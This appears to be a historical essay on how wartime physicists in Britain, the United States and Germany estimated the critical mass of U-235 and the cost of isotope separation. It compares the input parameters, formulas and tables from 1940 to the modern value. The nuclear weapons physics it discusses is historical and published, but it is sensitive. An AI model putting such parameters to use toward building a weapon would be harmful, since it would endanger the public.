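Frisch and Peierls proposed separating U-235 by thermal diffusion, a method that the German chemist Klaus Clusius had recently developed. The lighter isotope in a gas tends to collect near a hot surface. They calculated that one tube about a metre and a half long would raise the concentration of U-235 by about 40% between its ends. To produce 100 grams a day of U-235 at 90% purity, they estimated that a plant would need about 100,000 tubes, each yielding one milligram a day. They conceded that this "seems a large number" but expected that someone could design a more compact and cheaper system with the same effective area.

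At 100 grams a day, the plant would produce 600 grams in six days. It would take ten days to produce 1 kilogram, which Frisch and Peierls suggested as a suitable size for a bomb. They calculated that 5 kilograms, which would take 50 days, would release as much energy as several thousand tons of dynamite, and that 1 kilogram would release about 500 times less. The bomb they described to officials, equal to a thousand tons of dynamite, would therefore need somewhat more than 1 kilogram. They told officials that separation would take several months in the most favourable circumstances, presumably because someone would first have to build the plant.

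The amount of raw material also looked manageable. About 140 kilograms of natural uranium, or some 310 pounds, contMains a kilogram of U-235. This fits the Nuclear Museum's text of the memorandum, in which Frisch and Peierls speak of treating "a few hundred pounds of uranium". Other copies have "a substantial amount" instead. Such differences between reprints are common enough that *Comments on the Physics of the Frisch-Peierls Memorandum* (Reed, 2022) discusses the spread of transcription errors as a separate problem.

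Neither estimate would have been persuasive alone. At 100 grams a day, the plant would have needed about 205 years to produce the sphere a yard across that Wendell Furry had mentioned in April 1939, which would weigh about 7.5 tons. To finish in one year, a government would have needed some 20 million tubes, and Bohr's remark about the efforts of a whole country would have been fair. If Frisch and Peierls had known only that a bomb needed 600 grams, they could not have said whether producing that much would take a week or a century. Frisch recalled long afterwards that he and Peierls stared at each other and saw that a bomb might be possible once they had worked out that the tubes could produce a pound in a matter of weeks.

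Frisch and Peierls had less support for their estimate of effort than for their estimate of the critical size. Nobody had applied the separation method to uranium, and they expected uranium's chemistry to cause difficulties. They said in a single sentence that they lacked the experience with large chemical plants to give a reliable cost and that the cost was "certainly not prohibitive". They also warned that a German separation plant need not be large enough to attract attention. Yet they named the critical size as the only uncertainty in their conclusions. The output of a plant that nobody had designed, using a process untested on uranium, was surely at least as uncertain.

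This second estimate also shows that the argument could hold despite a large error in the first. The same plant would need 460 days, or about fifteen months, to produce the modern critical mass of 46 kilograms. A government at war could wait that long or build a larger plant. If the separation figures had been right, Frisch and Peierls could have known the correct critical mass and still told the British government that a bomb was practicable.

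### Where the 10 barns came from

Frisch and Peierls assumed a cross section of 10 barns and gave no source for it. They wrote that no experiment had shown how U-235 behaves when fast neutrons strike it, but they concluded from "rather simple theoretical arguments" that almost every collision produces fission, whatever the neutron's energy.

The most likely origin of the 10-barn fission cross section is a measurement made in Paris in 1939, when Goldstein and two colleagues found that the total cross section of natural uranium for fast neutrons was 10 to 11 barns. Chadwick says that this result seems to have influenced the memorandum. A total cross section includes collisions of every kind, and in natural uranium, which is more than 99% U-238, most collisions merely deflect the neutron. But if one assumes that U-235 has about the same total cross section as U-238, and that nearly every collision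 with a U-235 nucleus causes fission, then the fission cross section of U-235 is about 10 barns.

If Frisch and Peierls reasoned this way, the high cross section and the missing scattering both came from a single assumption about what happens in a collision. This would also fit Reed's earlier remark that they derived their value from scattering theory. They would have taken the share of collisions that cause fission from the theory and the number of collisions from the Paris experiment.

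Better evidence was already available in Bohr and Wheeler's theoretical paper on fission, published in the *Physical Review* in September 1939. The paper reported measurements by Merle Tuve of the Carnegie Institution in Washington, who found that natural uranium had a fission cross section of 0.003 barns for 0.6 MeV neutrons and 0.012 barns for 1 MeV neutrons. Bohr and Wheeler had predicted that neutrons below about 1 MeV would not split U-238, so the fissions at 0.6 MeV must have come from the 0.7% of nuclei that were U-235. Dividing 0.003 by 0.007 gives a cross section of about 0.4 barns for U-235, 25 times smaller than the value in the memorandum.

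Chadwick finds it strange that Frisch and Peierls seem not to have known of Tuve's result, because they knew the Bohr and Wheeler paper that contained it. Peierls had cited that paper in a note added in proof to his own 1939 article. James Chadwick, by contrast, could still name the page the result was on, 444, in an interview thirty years later.

Bohr had also supplied a theoretical limit. He expected the fission cross section for fast neutrons to be no larger than the area of the nucleus, about 1.7 barns, because a fast neutron has to enter a nucleus to split it. The total cross section can be larger, because a nucleus also deflects neutrons that pass close to it. The limit fails for slow neutrons, which quantum mechanics allows a nucleus to capture from much farther away. James Chadwick used the limit to see that 10 barns was much too high, and he suspected that Tuve's 0.4 was too low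 because it was so far below 1.7. The modern value is about 1.2 barns, so he was right about both.

Recent writers judge the assumption very differently. Pearson (2024), in *Comments on the Frisch-Peierls Estimate of the Critical Mass*, calls the 10 barns a conjecture that turned out far too high, but argues that the choice was "not unreasonable at the time". *Frisch's likely path to the 2.1 cm critical radius* (2026) is much harsher. It calls the value an invention, twenty times the fission cross section known in 1940, and objects that Frisch ignored a scattering cross section that physicists knew to be large. A March 1994 footnote in a reprint of the Frisch–Peierls memorandum calls the 10 barns "a surprising slip" and puts the correct figure about three times lower, but the modern value is about eight times lower than 10 barns.

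Reed attributes the low critical mass estimate to the overestimated cross section, but considers the technical paper good enough to serve as a primer for students today. His 2022 note also discusses the origin of the 0.8 and the data relevant to the choice of 10 barns.

The Houston paper also argues mathematically that Frisch needed both of his assumptions to put the number of neutrons per fission in the right place in Peierls's equation. The equation uses the average number of neutrons that emerge from a collision, which is 2.3 if every collision causes fission and lower if some collisions only scatter the neutron. With a value of 2.3, the solution gives the 0.8 directly.

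This account convincingly explains the factor of 0.8, but not the cross section of 10 barns. The ratio of critical radius to mean free path depends on the share of collisions that cause fission, not on the absolute size of the cross section. With no scattering and a fission cross section of 1 barn, the critical radius would still be 0.8 times the mean free path, but the mean free path would be ten times longer. To reach 10 barns, Frisch still needed a value for the total cross section, which came from the Paris measurement.

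The same paper calls both cross-section assumptions "vastly optimistic", but only the one for fission was. Scattering sends neutrons back into the metal, where they have another chance to split a nucleus, so leaving it out makes the calculated critical mass larger for a given fission cross section. Frisch and Peierls were optimistic because they counted the scattering collisions as fissions.

Pearson's leniency has some merit. No one had measured the fast-neutron cross section of separated U-235, so anyone who wanted a value had to infer it from natural uranium. At about the same time, John Dunning's group at Columbia was finding 400 to 500 barns for slow neutrons, and 10 barns may have looked modest by comparison. Had Frisch and Peierls used Tuve's figure, their cross section would have been wrong by a factor of three in the other direction.

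Overlooking Bohr's limit is harder to excuse, because applying it required no new experiment and Frisch had come to Birmingham from Bohr's institute in Copenhagen. A fission cross section six times the area of the nucleus should have made him check the figure. Assuming 10 barns was reasonable for seeing whether the question deserved more work, but it was not a sound basis for being "fairly confident" of a critical mass of a pound. It seems fairer to call this a "slip" than an "invention", but two physicists with the *Physical Review* at hand could have found the problem in an afternoon.

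### Question, formula and constant

The estimate of 600 grams depended on a new question, a formula already in print and a guessed constant. The table helps show how much each contributed by keeping the question and method fixed and changing only the cross section, using three values that a physicist could have defended in March 1940. The first column of masses follows the memorandum, with no scattering. The second uses the later Los Alamos formula and a modern transport cross section of 5 barns to show the effect of scattering. The density and the number of neutrons per fission stay at 15 and 2.3. The last column gives the time that the imagined plant would need at 100 grams a day.

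| Fission cross section | Basis | Mass without scattering | Mass with scattering | Time at 100 g a day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 barns | Frisch and Peierls's assumption | 0.6 kg | (leaves no room for scattering) | 6 days |
| 1.7 barns | Bohr's limit, the area of the nucleus | about 120 kg | about 65 kg | 2 to 3 years |
| 0.4 barns | Tuve's measurement | about 9,400 kg | about 1,200 kg | 33 to 260 years |

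The bottom row is evidence that the right question was not enough by itself. If Frisch had asked the same question and Peierls had then looked up the one published measurement that bore on it, they would have found a critical mass of between one and nine tons. That would have agreed with the vague expectation of 1939 and supported Bohr's view that separating enough U-235 was beyond any ordinary industry, and they might well have dropped the matter. Not knowing Tuve's result probably helped them reach a conclusion closer to the truth.

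The guess was closer only in the sense that it led to the right answer about whether a determined government could produce enough U-235 for a bomb, when the measurement would have led to the wrong one. As a ratio, 600 grams is further from 46 kilograms (a factor of 77) than 1,200 kilograms is (a factor of 26).

The formula contributed least to the result. Peierls had the necessary mathematics in 1939, and it had been in a public journal for months without changing anyone's mind, including his own. Other formulas would also have served. With the same inputs, Perrin's gives 4.4 kilograms and the later Los Alamos formula gives 440 grams, so the choice of method changed the answer by a factor of ten at most. Peierls's formula looks very different from the one Robert Serber taught at Los Alamos, but *Equivalence of the Peierls and Serber Wartime Expressions for the Critical Radius* (Reed, 2026)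 shows that the two are identical in the limit where the number of neutrons per fission is of order one.

The remaining differences are the question Frisch and Peierls asked and the constant they used, and the modern value of 46 kilograms lets us separate their effects. With correct inputs, calculating how much pure U-235 a fast-neutron reaction needs gives tens of kilograms. The drop from tons to tens of kilograms therefore came from changing the question. The old figures in tons were for another material, as with Perrin's oxide, or did not come from any published calculation. The further drop to 600 grams came from an incorrect constant.

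The question had this effect only because the true cross section happens to be a little over 1 barn. If Tuve's value of 0.4 barns had been correct, the answer would have been about a ton, and the physicists who expected a bomb too heavy for an aeroplane would have been right. Frisch and Peierls had no evidence to show which value was right. They had found the right thing to calculate, but the answer depended on a property of U-235 that nobody had yet measured directly.

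Frisch and Peierls seem to have regarded the question as the valuable part. In the paper for officials, they pointed out that all the relevant theoretical data were already published, so Germany might be developing the weapon. But they thought it quite possible that nobody there had realised what separating the isotopes would allow. They asked for secrecy because any rumour connecting separation with a bomb might set a German scientist "thinking along the right lines". They did not single out the figure of a pound for secrecy, and a competent theorist could work it out once he knew that it was worth the trouble.

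Frisch and Peierls took the two papers to Oliphant, who forwarded them to Henry Tizard, the adviser who had thought a bomb could not be made. According to Reed, Tizard asked George Thomson to convene a committee on the matter. Frisch and Peierls could not serve on it because they were refugees, but Thomson later arranged for them to be consultants. James Chadwick, who knew what was on page 444, was a member.

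## 1940 to 1945: the estimate rises again

James Chadwick doubted both estimates of U-235's fission cross-section, the 10 barns in the Frisch–Peierls memorandum and the 0.4 barns implied by Tuve's data. The critical mass would be about a pound at 10 barns and more than a ton at 0.4. Thomson's committee, soon code-named MAUD, could hardly advise the government on a bomb with the mass that uncertain. It needed to know how readily fast neutrons split U-235, but nobody had enough separated U-235 to measure this directly.

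### Measuring U-235 without separating it

Physicists worked around this problem with the method that had yielded the 0.4 barns. They used natural uranium and neutrons with energies below 1 MeV, which split almost none of the U-238.

Frisch made the first of these wartime measurements himself, with his colleague Titterton, before he moved from Birmingham to Liverpool in August 1940. They exposed natural uranium to neutrons of 0.2 to 1 MeV from a radium-beryllium source and found a cross-section of 2.3 barns, less than a quarter of the value in the memorandum. James Chadwick later noted in a margin that this was the first reasonable measurement but "still very rough".

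That autumn, James Chadwick, Frisch and their collaborators used the Liverpool cyclotron to fire protons at lithium, which produced neutrons of better-known energy. They measured a U-235 fission cross section of 2.1 barns at 0.35 MeV and 1.5 barns at 0.8 MeV, and thought these values were accurate to within a factor of two. The modern values are 1.2 and 1.1 barns, according to Mark Chadwick. In Cambridge, Egon Bretscher worked at a higher energy, 1.8 MeV, where U-238 also splits, and could show only that the U-235 cross section was below 2.8 barns. He concluded that measuring it more accurately would require enriched uranium.

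Within a year, these experiments replaced the 10-barn cross section with lower values, but those values were still too high, as were most measurements until 1945. Mark Chadwick attributes this to some neutrons losing energy in the surrounding equipment before they reached the uranium. U-235 splits more readily when the neutrons are slower, so the slowed neutrons caused extra fissions and inflated the measured cross section. The errors were therefore mostly in the same direction, and as the experiments improved, the accepted cross section fell and the estimated critical mass rose.

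### The MAUD report

In July 1941 the MAUD Committee (1941) told the British government that an effective bomb was possible with about 25 pounds (11 kilograms) of U-235. The committee wrote that it had entered the project "with more skepticism than belief". Its best estimate of the critical mass was 9 kilograms, and its pessimistic estimate was 43 kilograms.

The committee's best estimate, 9 kilograms, was 15 times the figure in the memorandum. Its fission cross section of 2 barns would on its own have given 75 kilograms in the 1940 formula. The estimate was lower because the committee also assumed a density of 19.6 grams per cubic centimetre instead of 15 and 3 neutrons per fission instead of 2.3, and allowed for scattering.

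The committee's treatment of scattering corrected the main confusion of 1940. The total cross section of natural uranium for 1 MeV neutrons was 7 to 10 barns, close to the Paris value that had probably misled Frisch and Peierls. The committee reasoned that about half of this came from collisions that barely deflect the neutron and so matter little for the critical size. That left a transport cross section of 3.5 to 5 barns, and fission accounted for only part of that. The modern value for the transport cross section is just under 5 barns, so physicists got this input right before any of the others.

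Reed attributes the committee's low answer to the optimistic parameters it used in Peierls's 1939 formulas. The Los Alamos formula closely reproduces the 9 kilograms and helps show how much each parameter contributed. Lowering the neutrons per fission from 3 to the modern 2.57 would alone have raised the estimate to about 16 kilograms. Lowering the fission cross section from 2 barns to 1.24 would alone have raised it to about 29. Together, the two errors made the estimate too low by a factor of five.

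For the pessimistic case, the committee assumed a fission cross section of 1.5 barns, 2.5 neutrons per fission and a transport cross section of 3.5 barns. This gave a critical mass of 43 kilograms, close to the modern value of 46. The agreement is partly luck, because the fission cross section was still too high and the transport cross section too low, and these errors shift the estimate in opposite directions. But unlike Frisch and Peierls, the committee had stated what values it would expect if the measurements turned out badly, and had calculated the critical mass that would follow.

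The committee also argued that the uncertainty mattered little for the decision, since it was "most unlikely" that the critical size was wrong by enough to upset its general conclusions. This reasoning was sound, because the proposed plant would produce a kilogram of U-235 a day, enough for one critical mass in 9 days on the best estimate and 43 days on the pessimistic one. Either was acceptable in a war that the government expected to last for years.

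The committee also admitted that nobody could test the principle on a small scale, because an amount below the critical mass is inert. Any real test would need the full amount, and therefore most of the plant. By then, the nuclear physics was less worrying than the rest of the scheme. In October 1941, James Chadwick told two American scientists visiting England that there was a 99% chance of an explosive reaction if someone could supply pure U-235.

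### Compton's reports

American officials were well behind Frisch and Peierls. In the spring of 1941 the National Academy of Sciences asked a committee under the physicist Arthur Compton to review the military uses of fission. Its first report, *Report of the Uranium Committee*, delivered on 17 May, described a chain reaction that relied on carbon or beryllium to slow the neutrons. Fourteen months earlier, Frisch and Peierls had dismissed that kind of reaction as the basis for a bomb.

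Most of the report concerned reactor experiments and their cost. Compton listed three possible uses: scattering radioactive material over enemy territory, driving submarines and making bombs. He wrote that a bomb would probably need a strong concentration of U-235, or of some other element that thermal (slow) neutrons can split. He gave no critical mass, saying only that a chain reaction should be easy with a "sufficiently large" quantity of U-235, and that separating enough would take three to five years on optimistic estimates.

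Compton's committee predicted the date better than the British did. It thought that atomic bombs could "hardly be anticipated before 1945", while the MAUD Committee, relying on industrial advice, expected the material for a first bomb by the end of 1943. Compton's committee had not yet considered the right reaction, but it was judging how long a large industrial development takes, which did not require knowing which neutrons cause the fissions.

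Ord writes that the American programme did not consider a fast-neutron U-235 bomb for two years, until the British explained it. That seems right for the official committees, though Szilard had used the phrase "fast neutron bomb" at Columbia in 1939. According to Ord, Lyman Briggs, who still ran the American uranium committee, filed the British MAUD report away without showing it to his scientists. Oliphant found this out when he flew over from Birmingham to ask why nobody had replied.

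A liaison office in London had meanwhile passed a draft to Vannevar Bush, who directed American wartime research, and James Conant, the president of Harvard. *Turning the Corner*, a chapter of a history of the Manhattan Project, dates this to July 1941, a few days after a second Academy report had disappointed Bush. Bush asked Compton for a third review, this time telling him to address the critical mass and the destructive power, partly to check the British results.

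The National Academy of Sciences (1941) report of 6 November put the critical mass for an explosive reaction in U-235 between 2 and 100 kilograms. *Arthur Compton's 1941 Analysis of Explosive Fission in U-235*, a conference paper on the report's physics, calls the report arguably the parent of the *Los Alamos Primer*, the lectures that introduced new arrivals to the bomb project in 1943. In one worked case, Compton calculated 3.4 kilograms using 3 neutrons per fission and a fission cross section of 3 barns, which was well above the British measurements.

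The range of 2 to 100 kilograms included the true value, but it was too wide to be much of a check on the MAUD figures, since both 9 and 43 kilograms fell inside it. It was also barely narrower than the range of 1 to 100 kilograms that American physicists had commonly quoted in the summer of 1940, though confidence had grown that some amount in this range would explode. In February 1942, at Compton's request, Gregory Breit and Robert Oppenheimer studied the problem again and arrived at 5 kilograms. Nearly two years after the memorandum, the central British and American estimates were still under 10 kilograms, and governments were making their first large commitments on that basis.

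### Los Alamos, 1943

By November 1942 Oppenheimer was telling Peierls that the fission cross section was about 2 barns, with an uncertainty of half a barn. Across that range, the Los Alamos formula gives critical masses from about 19 kilograms (at 2.5 barns) to about 66 kilograms (at 1.5 barns), assuming 2.2 neutrons per fission and a transport cross section of 5 barns.

At the laboratory's first conference, in April 1943, Oppenheimer used a fission cross section of 1.5 barns, 2.2 neutrons per fission, a transport cross section of 4 barns and a density of 19. He reported that with these inputs, elementary diffusion theory gave a critical mass of 200 kilograms and a more exact theory gave 60.

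The difference comes from what happens at the edge of the ball. Elementary diffusion theory assumes that the density of neutrons falls to zero at the surface. Hans Bethe, who led the theorists, explained that it is more accurate to let the density reach zero some distance outside the surface. Neutrons are then more plentiful near the edge, they cause more fissions there, and a smaller ball is enough. For a ball hundreds of mean free paths across, this would make no practical difference, but the radius of a critical ball of U-235 is only about two transport mean free paths. (The diffusion calculation with which Reed obtained about 45 kilograms from modern data treats the surface more carefully than the elementary version does.)

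With Oppenheimer's inputs, the correction divides the radius by about 1.4 and so the mass by about 2.8. That should have lowered the estimate from a little over 200 kilograms to 77, but Oppenheimer gave 60. Mark Chadwick, who noticed the discrepancy, wonders whether it came from Oppenheimer's well-known carelessness with arithmetic.

This improvement in the theory lowered the estimate, while better data were raising it. The fall from 200 to 60 kilograms corrected a cruder calculation and did not cast doubt on the British figures, because the MAUD Committee had already used formulas suited to a small ball. Oppenheimer's 60 kilograms was nearly seven times the committee's best estimate of 9 because he assumed fewer neutrons and a smaller fission cross section.

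The estimates also varied within the spring of 1943. That March, in a memorandum on the new laboratory, the physicist Richard Tolman put the critical mass at 30 kilograms, give or take 15. Mark Chadwick found no one else in the wartime Los Alamos documents who gave a numerical uncertainty for a critical mass. Even Tolman's upper limit of 45 kilograms was slightly below the true value and far below the 270 kilograms that Mark Chadwick thinks the data of the time allowed.

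### Swings in the requirement

In the autumn of 1943 Enrico Fermi reported a new measurement of the number of neutrons per fission, 2.0 instead of 2.2. Bethe's division adopted the new value immediately because of Fermi's reputation, and its October report put the critical mass at 83 kilograms. Oppenheimer warned General Leslie Groves, who commanded the Manhattan Project, that this small change meant a 40% increase in the material required.

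The estimate changed so much because the figure for surplus neutrons per fission, beyond the one needed to sustain the chain reaction, fell by 17%, from 1.2 to 1.0. Under the Los Alamos formula, that drop raises the bare critical mass by about half.

Fermi's revision moved the estimate away from the modern value, which is 2.41 neutrons per fission for slow neutrons, which the experiments mostly used, and 2.57 for fast ones. In early 1944 Emilio Segrè found 2.15 and Fermi 2.18. In June 1944 a Los Alamos group under John Williams obtained 2.44, within about 1% of the modern slow-neutron value. Another group measured the fission cross section at 1 MeV as 1.33 barns, with an error of 5%. They compared fissions with the recoil of hydrogen nuclei, whose cross section Williams had already determined well.

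Mark Chadwick describes alternating depression and elation at Los Alamos as the required quantities of material rose and fell. He documents changes in the calculated requirement but no case in which Groves altered an order for U-235 because of one. Groves had little room to do so, since workers had broken ground for the first separation plant at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, in February 1943, two months before Oppenheimer presented his estimate of 60 kilograms (Popp, de Klerk and Reed, 2026, *How Realistic Was the Threat of "Hitler's Atomic Bomb"?*). A larger requirement mainly meant a longer wait for the first bomb.

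Direct evidence came only after large balls of enriched uranium reached Los Alamos in April 1945. Experimenters could then measure how close an assembly below the critical size was to sustaining a chain reaction, and extrapolate to the critical mass without relying on separate values for each cross section. They obtained 50.8 kilograms for a bare sphere of U-235, within 10% of the modern value. By then the project had spent most of its money, more than half of it in 1944.

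The table lists estimates of the bare critical mass of U-235, from the memorandum's figure to the modern value. Mark Chadwick collected the inputs from the original documents.

| Date | Estimate | Fission cross section (barns) | Neutrons per fission | Transport cross section (barns) | Density (g/cm³) | Critical mass (kg) | Range (kg) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 1940 | Frisch and Peierls | 10 | 2.3 | 10 (no scattering) | 15 | 0.6 | none given |
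| July 1941 | MAUD Committee, most likely | 2 | 3 | 5 | 19.6 | 9 | 9 to 43 |
| July 1941 | MAUD Committee, pessimistic | 1.5 | 2.5 | 3.5 | 19.6 | 43 | 9 to 43 |
| November 1941 | Compton, one worked case | 3 | 3 | 9 | 18.6 | 3.4 | 2 to 100 |
| February 1942 | Breit and Oppenheimer | – | – | – | – | 5 | – |
| March 1943 | Tolman | – | – | – | – | 30 | 15 to 45 |
| April 1943 | Oppenheimer | 1.5 | 2.2 | 4 | 19 | 60 (200 by elementary diffusion theory) | 27 to 270, by Mark Chadwick's later reckoning |
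| October 1943 | Bethe | 1.6 | 2.0 | 5 | 19 | 83 | – |
| March 1945 | Serber's inputs, mass calculated by Mark Chadwick | 1.34 | 2.4 | 4.7 | 18.7 | 66 | 52 to 80 |
| 1945 | Extrapolation from assemblies below the critical size | – | – | – | – | 50.8 | 48 to 53 |
| 2018 data | Modern computer simulation | 1.24 | 2.57 | 5.0 | 18.9 | 46.4 | 45 to 48 |

The modern range reflects only the uncertainty in the nuclear data. In the early 1950s, experiments on Godiva, a bare assembly of highly enriched uranium, determined the true value about ten times more precisely.

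### The errors that cancelled

Oppenheimer's 1943 estimate of 60 kilograms was close to the 66 kilograms calculated from the much better data of 1945. Mark Chadwick calls this a lucky coincidence. The 1943 value for the fission cross section was too high, which lowered the estimate, and the value for the number of neutrons per fission was too low, which raised it.

The Los Alamos formula lets us separate the effects of the two errors in Oppenheimer's inputs. His inputs give a critical mass of 77 kilograms. Using the modern fission cross section alone raises this to about 119 kilograms, while using the modern number of neutrons per fission alone lowers it to about 40. Correcting both gives about 64 kilograms, a much smaller change than either correction makes alone, because the errors partly cancel.

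The stability of the estimate is therefore a poor guide to what the laboratory had learned. The calculated mass changed by only 6 kilograms between 1943 and 1945, but the uncertainty narrowed from a range of 27–270 kilograms to about 20% either way. When two estimates each depend on several uncertain inputs, their agreement is weak evidence for either of them.

Errors in the 1940 calculation also offset one another, but far less completely. Frisch and Peierls made one very large mistake that lowered their estimate of the mass and three smaller ones that raised it. The steps below go from their figure to the modern one, correcting one input at a time.

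| Correction | Critical mass after it |
|---|---|
| The 1940 calculation | 0.6 kg |
| Fission cross section from 10 barns to 1.2 | about 350 kg |
| Density from 15 to 18.9 grams per cubic centimetre | about 220 kg |
| Scattering included, with a transport cross section of 5 barns | about 90 kg |
| Neutrons per fission from 2.3 to 2.57 | about 60 kg |
| Full computer simulation with modern data | 46 kg |

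The cross section falls by a factor of 8.3. The critical mass varies as the inverse cube of the cross section, so it rises by a factor of about 580, from 600 grams to 350 kilograms. The mass also varies as the inverse square of the density, and using the correct density reduces it by a little over a third.

The 1940 formula doesn't account for scattering, so the remaining steps use the Los Alamos formula. Including scattering cuts the estimated mass by more than half, and using the higher number of neutrons per fission cuts the remainder by about a third. The last step raises the fission cross section slightly, from 1.2 barns to 1.24, but mostly it corrects the Los Alamos formula's overestimate of the mass. Making the corrections in a different order would change how much each one contributes, but not the final estimate.

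The three smaller corrections and the better calculation together reduce the mass by a factor of seven to eight. Without the errors they fix, the memorandum's estimate would have been even further below the true value. With the right density and number of neutrons, but still with a cross-section of 10 barns and no scattering, the Los Alamos formula gives a critical mass of about 150 grams.

### Forecast and actual cost

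By 1941 the British committee had bracketed the critical mass fairly well, and the one serious shortcoming in its estimate was an optimistic choice of inputs. Its cost estimate was much worse. The committee expected a plant making a kilogram of U-235 a day to cost about £5 million, or $20 million at the wartime exchange rate. Ord calculates that the plants that made the uranium for the first bomb cost at least $870 million, more than 40 times as much.

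Almost all of this overrun came from the effort needed to produce each kilogram. The low critical mass estimate explains little of it, because the American plants' output was not much larger than the MAUD Committee had described. Ord reports that by the end of the war the plants were making enough enriched uranium for one bomb every two months. The Hiroshima bomb contained 64 kilograms of uranium enriched to 80% U-235, so this is about 1.1 kilograms a day. Popp and colleagues give 165 kilograms for the period from mid-August to the end of 1945, or about 1.2 kilograms a day. The Americans therefore paid more than 40 times the forecast price for roughly the same capacity.

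Part of the reason is that the Americans did not know which process would work, so they paid for several. The committee had recommended gaseous diffusion, which forces a gaseous uranium compound through barriers full of tiny holes that the lighter molecules pass through slightly more often. Groves built a gaseous diffusion plant and an electromagnetic plant at similar cost. Yet gaseous diffusion alone took about 27% of the Manhattan Project's budget, and 89% of that went on construction. That construction cost roughly $440 million, more than 20 times the British forecast for the whole job, and the plant worked in combination with the others.

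The MAUD Committee had little to base its cost estimate on. It wrote that it had gone nearly as far as it could on a laboratory scale, and it had not yet tested a model with 20 stages. It assumed the plant would use only existing types of gauze and expected finer ones to make it smaller and cheaper. The plant later built at Oak Ridge had 2,892 processing tanks, and trouble making the barriers delayed its first use until January 1945.

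Thermal diffusion, the separation method that Frisch and Peierls had proposed in 1940, also fell short. In their memorandum, they had envisaged using 100,000 tubes to produce 90% U-235. The thermal diffusion plant at Oak Ridge was designed only to raise the share of U-235 from 0.7% to 0.86%, as a first stage for the other processes. So the estimate of effort that had made the bomb look practicable in 1940 was wrong about the method as well as the cost.

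Running costs were also far above the forecast. Ord puts the MAUD estimate at $1.4 million per bomb and the actual figure at $97 million, about 70 times as much. The actual figure is $291 million of operating costs, up to the end of 1945, divided among three bombs' worth of uranium, so it includes the expensive period when the plants were starting up. Each bomb also used five or six times as much uranium as the committee expected, so the ratio per kilogram is closer to 12.

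The ratio of 70 may be too low. Ord assumes the British plant would make ten bombs a year, but the committee's report says three a month, or 36 a year. He doesn't show how he calculated the forecast of $1.4 million per bomb. If he divided an annual running cost by ten bombs, the forecast should have been about $390,000 per bomb, and the true ratio would be around 250. His figure for the cost of the plant doesn't have this problem, because the committee stated it directly.

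Bohr had remarked that a bomb would take the efforts of a whole country. He was right that separation would need industry on a national scale, but the Manhattan Project used only a small part of the country's resources. By Ord's figures, it took about 0.4% of American output and 0.2% of the workforce at its peak, and Popp and colleagues add that Oak Ridge used close to 1% of the country's electricity by the end of the war.

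Frisch and Peierls were therefore right that a U-235 bomb was feasible, although their critical mass was about 75 times too low and the first detailed British forecast of the plant's cost was more than 40 times too low. Their conclusion held because the United States had enough money to build the bomb despite both errors. The American plants cost more than £200 million at the wartime exchange rate, whereas the British government had been told to expect £5 million. Popp and colleagues judge that a uranium bomb on the American pattern was beyond Germany's means. Whether a bomb was feasible during the war depended on how much the country building it could spend, as well as on the physics.

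## Estimates in Germany, the Soviet Union and Japan

Frisch and Peierls used only published physics, so physicists elsewhere could have done the same calculation. According to *The Peculiarities of the German Uranium Project (1939–1945)* (Popp and de Klerk, 2023), the Germans were still part of the open international exchange when they planned their uranium work in the autumn of 1939.

A German army report of early 1942 put the critical mass at 10 to 100 kilograms, though the German record contains no calculation behind that figure. Werner Heisenberg's remarks about tons date from August 1945, after the war in Europe had ended. The record doesn't support the popular story, which the *New York Times* repeated in 2005, that Heisenberg put Germany off a uranium bomb by calculating a critical mass that was far too high.

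### A reactor formula that also fitted a bomb

Heisenberg wrote his theory of chain reactions for German Army Ordnance in two parts, dated 6 December 1939 and 29 February 1940. He imagined a ball of uranium of radius R with a source at its centre that emits n neutrons a second, and calculated n′, the number that leave the surface each second. For a bare ball, Meyer and Schwarz give his result as

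n′/n = (R/l) / sin(R/l)

Here l is the diffusion length, which is long if neutrons travel far between collisions and short if they multiply quickly. As R approaches πl, the sine approaches zero and n′ grows without limit. Above that radius there is no steady state, and the number of neutrons keeps increasing. So πl is the critical radius, and a thick tamper halves it to πl/2.

McCauley (2024), in *Heisenberg's 1939 reactor theory, Serber's 1943 Los Alamos Primer*, points out that the critical radius in this result doesn't depend on the source at the centre, so the formula also holds for a bomb, which has no such source. McCauley thinks Heisenberg misinterpreted this independence. For pure U-235, the critical radius πl is the same expression that Perrin had used for uranium oxide. With modern data it gives a radius of about 12 centimetres and a mass of roughly 140 kilograms, far less than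 a ton. This mass is still three times too high, because elementary diffusion theory treats the edge of the ball crudely.

But Heisenberg did not have modern data. With the cross section of 0.4 barns implied by Tuve's published measurement, and 2.3 neutrons per fission, his formula gives a critical mass of about a ton of pure U-235. If he had asked in December 1939 how much a bomb needed, and had looked up the best available number, he might have been more discouraged than before.

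Heisenberg did not ask this question in his report, which discusses explosives on only two of its 41 pages and without any mathematics. Meyer and Schwarz quote a passage from *Heisenberg and the critical mass* in which Bernstein (2002) found it remarkable that Heisenberg went no further.

Heisenberg said that an explosive needed almost pure U-235, but his reason was wrong. He thought that even a little U-238 would capture the neutrons at its resonance, the low energy at which it absorbs them strongly. Popp and de Klerk explain that the neutrons in a bomb never slow down that far. U-238 is harmful in a bomb because it rarely splits. Heisenberg's reasoning came from reactors, where neutrons pass through the resonance as they slow down.

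In May 1940 Paul Müller, a young theorist on the project, extended the reactor idea by describing an explosive with water to slow the neutrons and at least 70% more U-235 atoms than U-238 atoms. Meyer and Schwarz argue that this is little evidence of Heisenberg's thinking, because Heisenberg had already insisted on almost pure U-235. But Popp and de Klerk report that Heisenberg had Müller confirm his purity condition, so the two men's thinking may have been connected.

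### Kilograms during the war

The inventor Manfred von Ardenne, who ran a private laboratory in Berlin, later recalled asking Heisenberg and Otto Hahn how many grams of pure U-235 would set off a chain reaction. Both answered "a few kilograms". His memoirs place these conversations in 1940, but the timeline in the same book dates Heisenberg's visit to 28 November 1941 and Hahn's to 12 December.

In February 1942 German Army Ordnance reviewed the project in an unsigned 144-page report. It estimated that an explosive would need 10 to 100 kilograms of either U-235 or plutonium, which the Germans expected a reactor to produce from U-238. The range includes the modern value of 46 kilograms for U-235 and is narrower than the American range of 2 to 100 kilograms from November 1941. Someone who compared only these estimates would not have thought that Germany was behind.

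But Popp and colleagues found that the technical part of the report covers only the fission of U-235 by slow neutrons and of U-238 by fast ones. It leaves out the fission of U-235 by fast neutrons, which a uranium bomb depends on. On explosives, it cites only the early work by Heisenberg and Müller on an exploding reactor. The range may have been a guess. Uranium balls with radii of 5 and 11 centimetres weigh about 10 and 105 kilograms, so anyone who supposed that the critical radius was roughly one mean free path could have arrived at this range without solving an equation.

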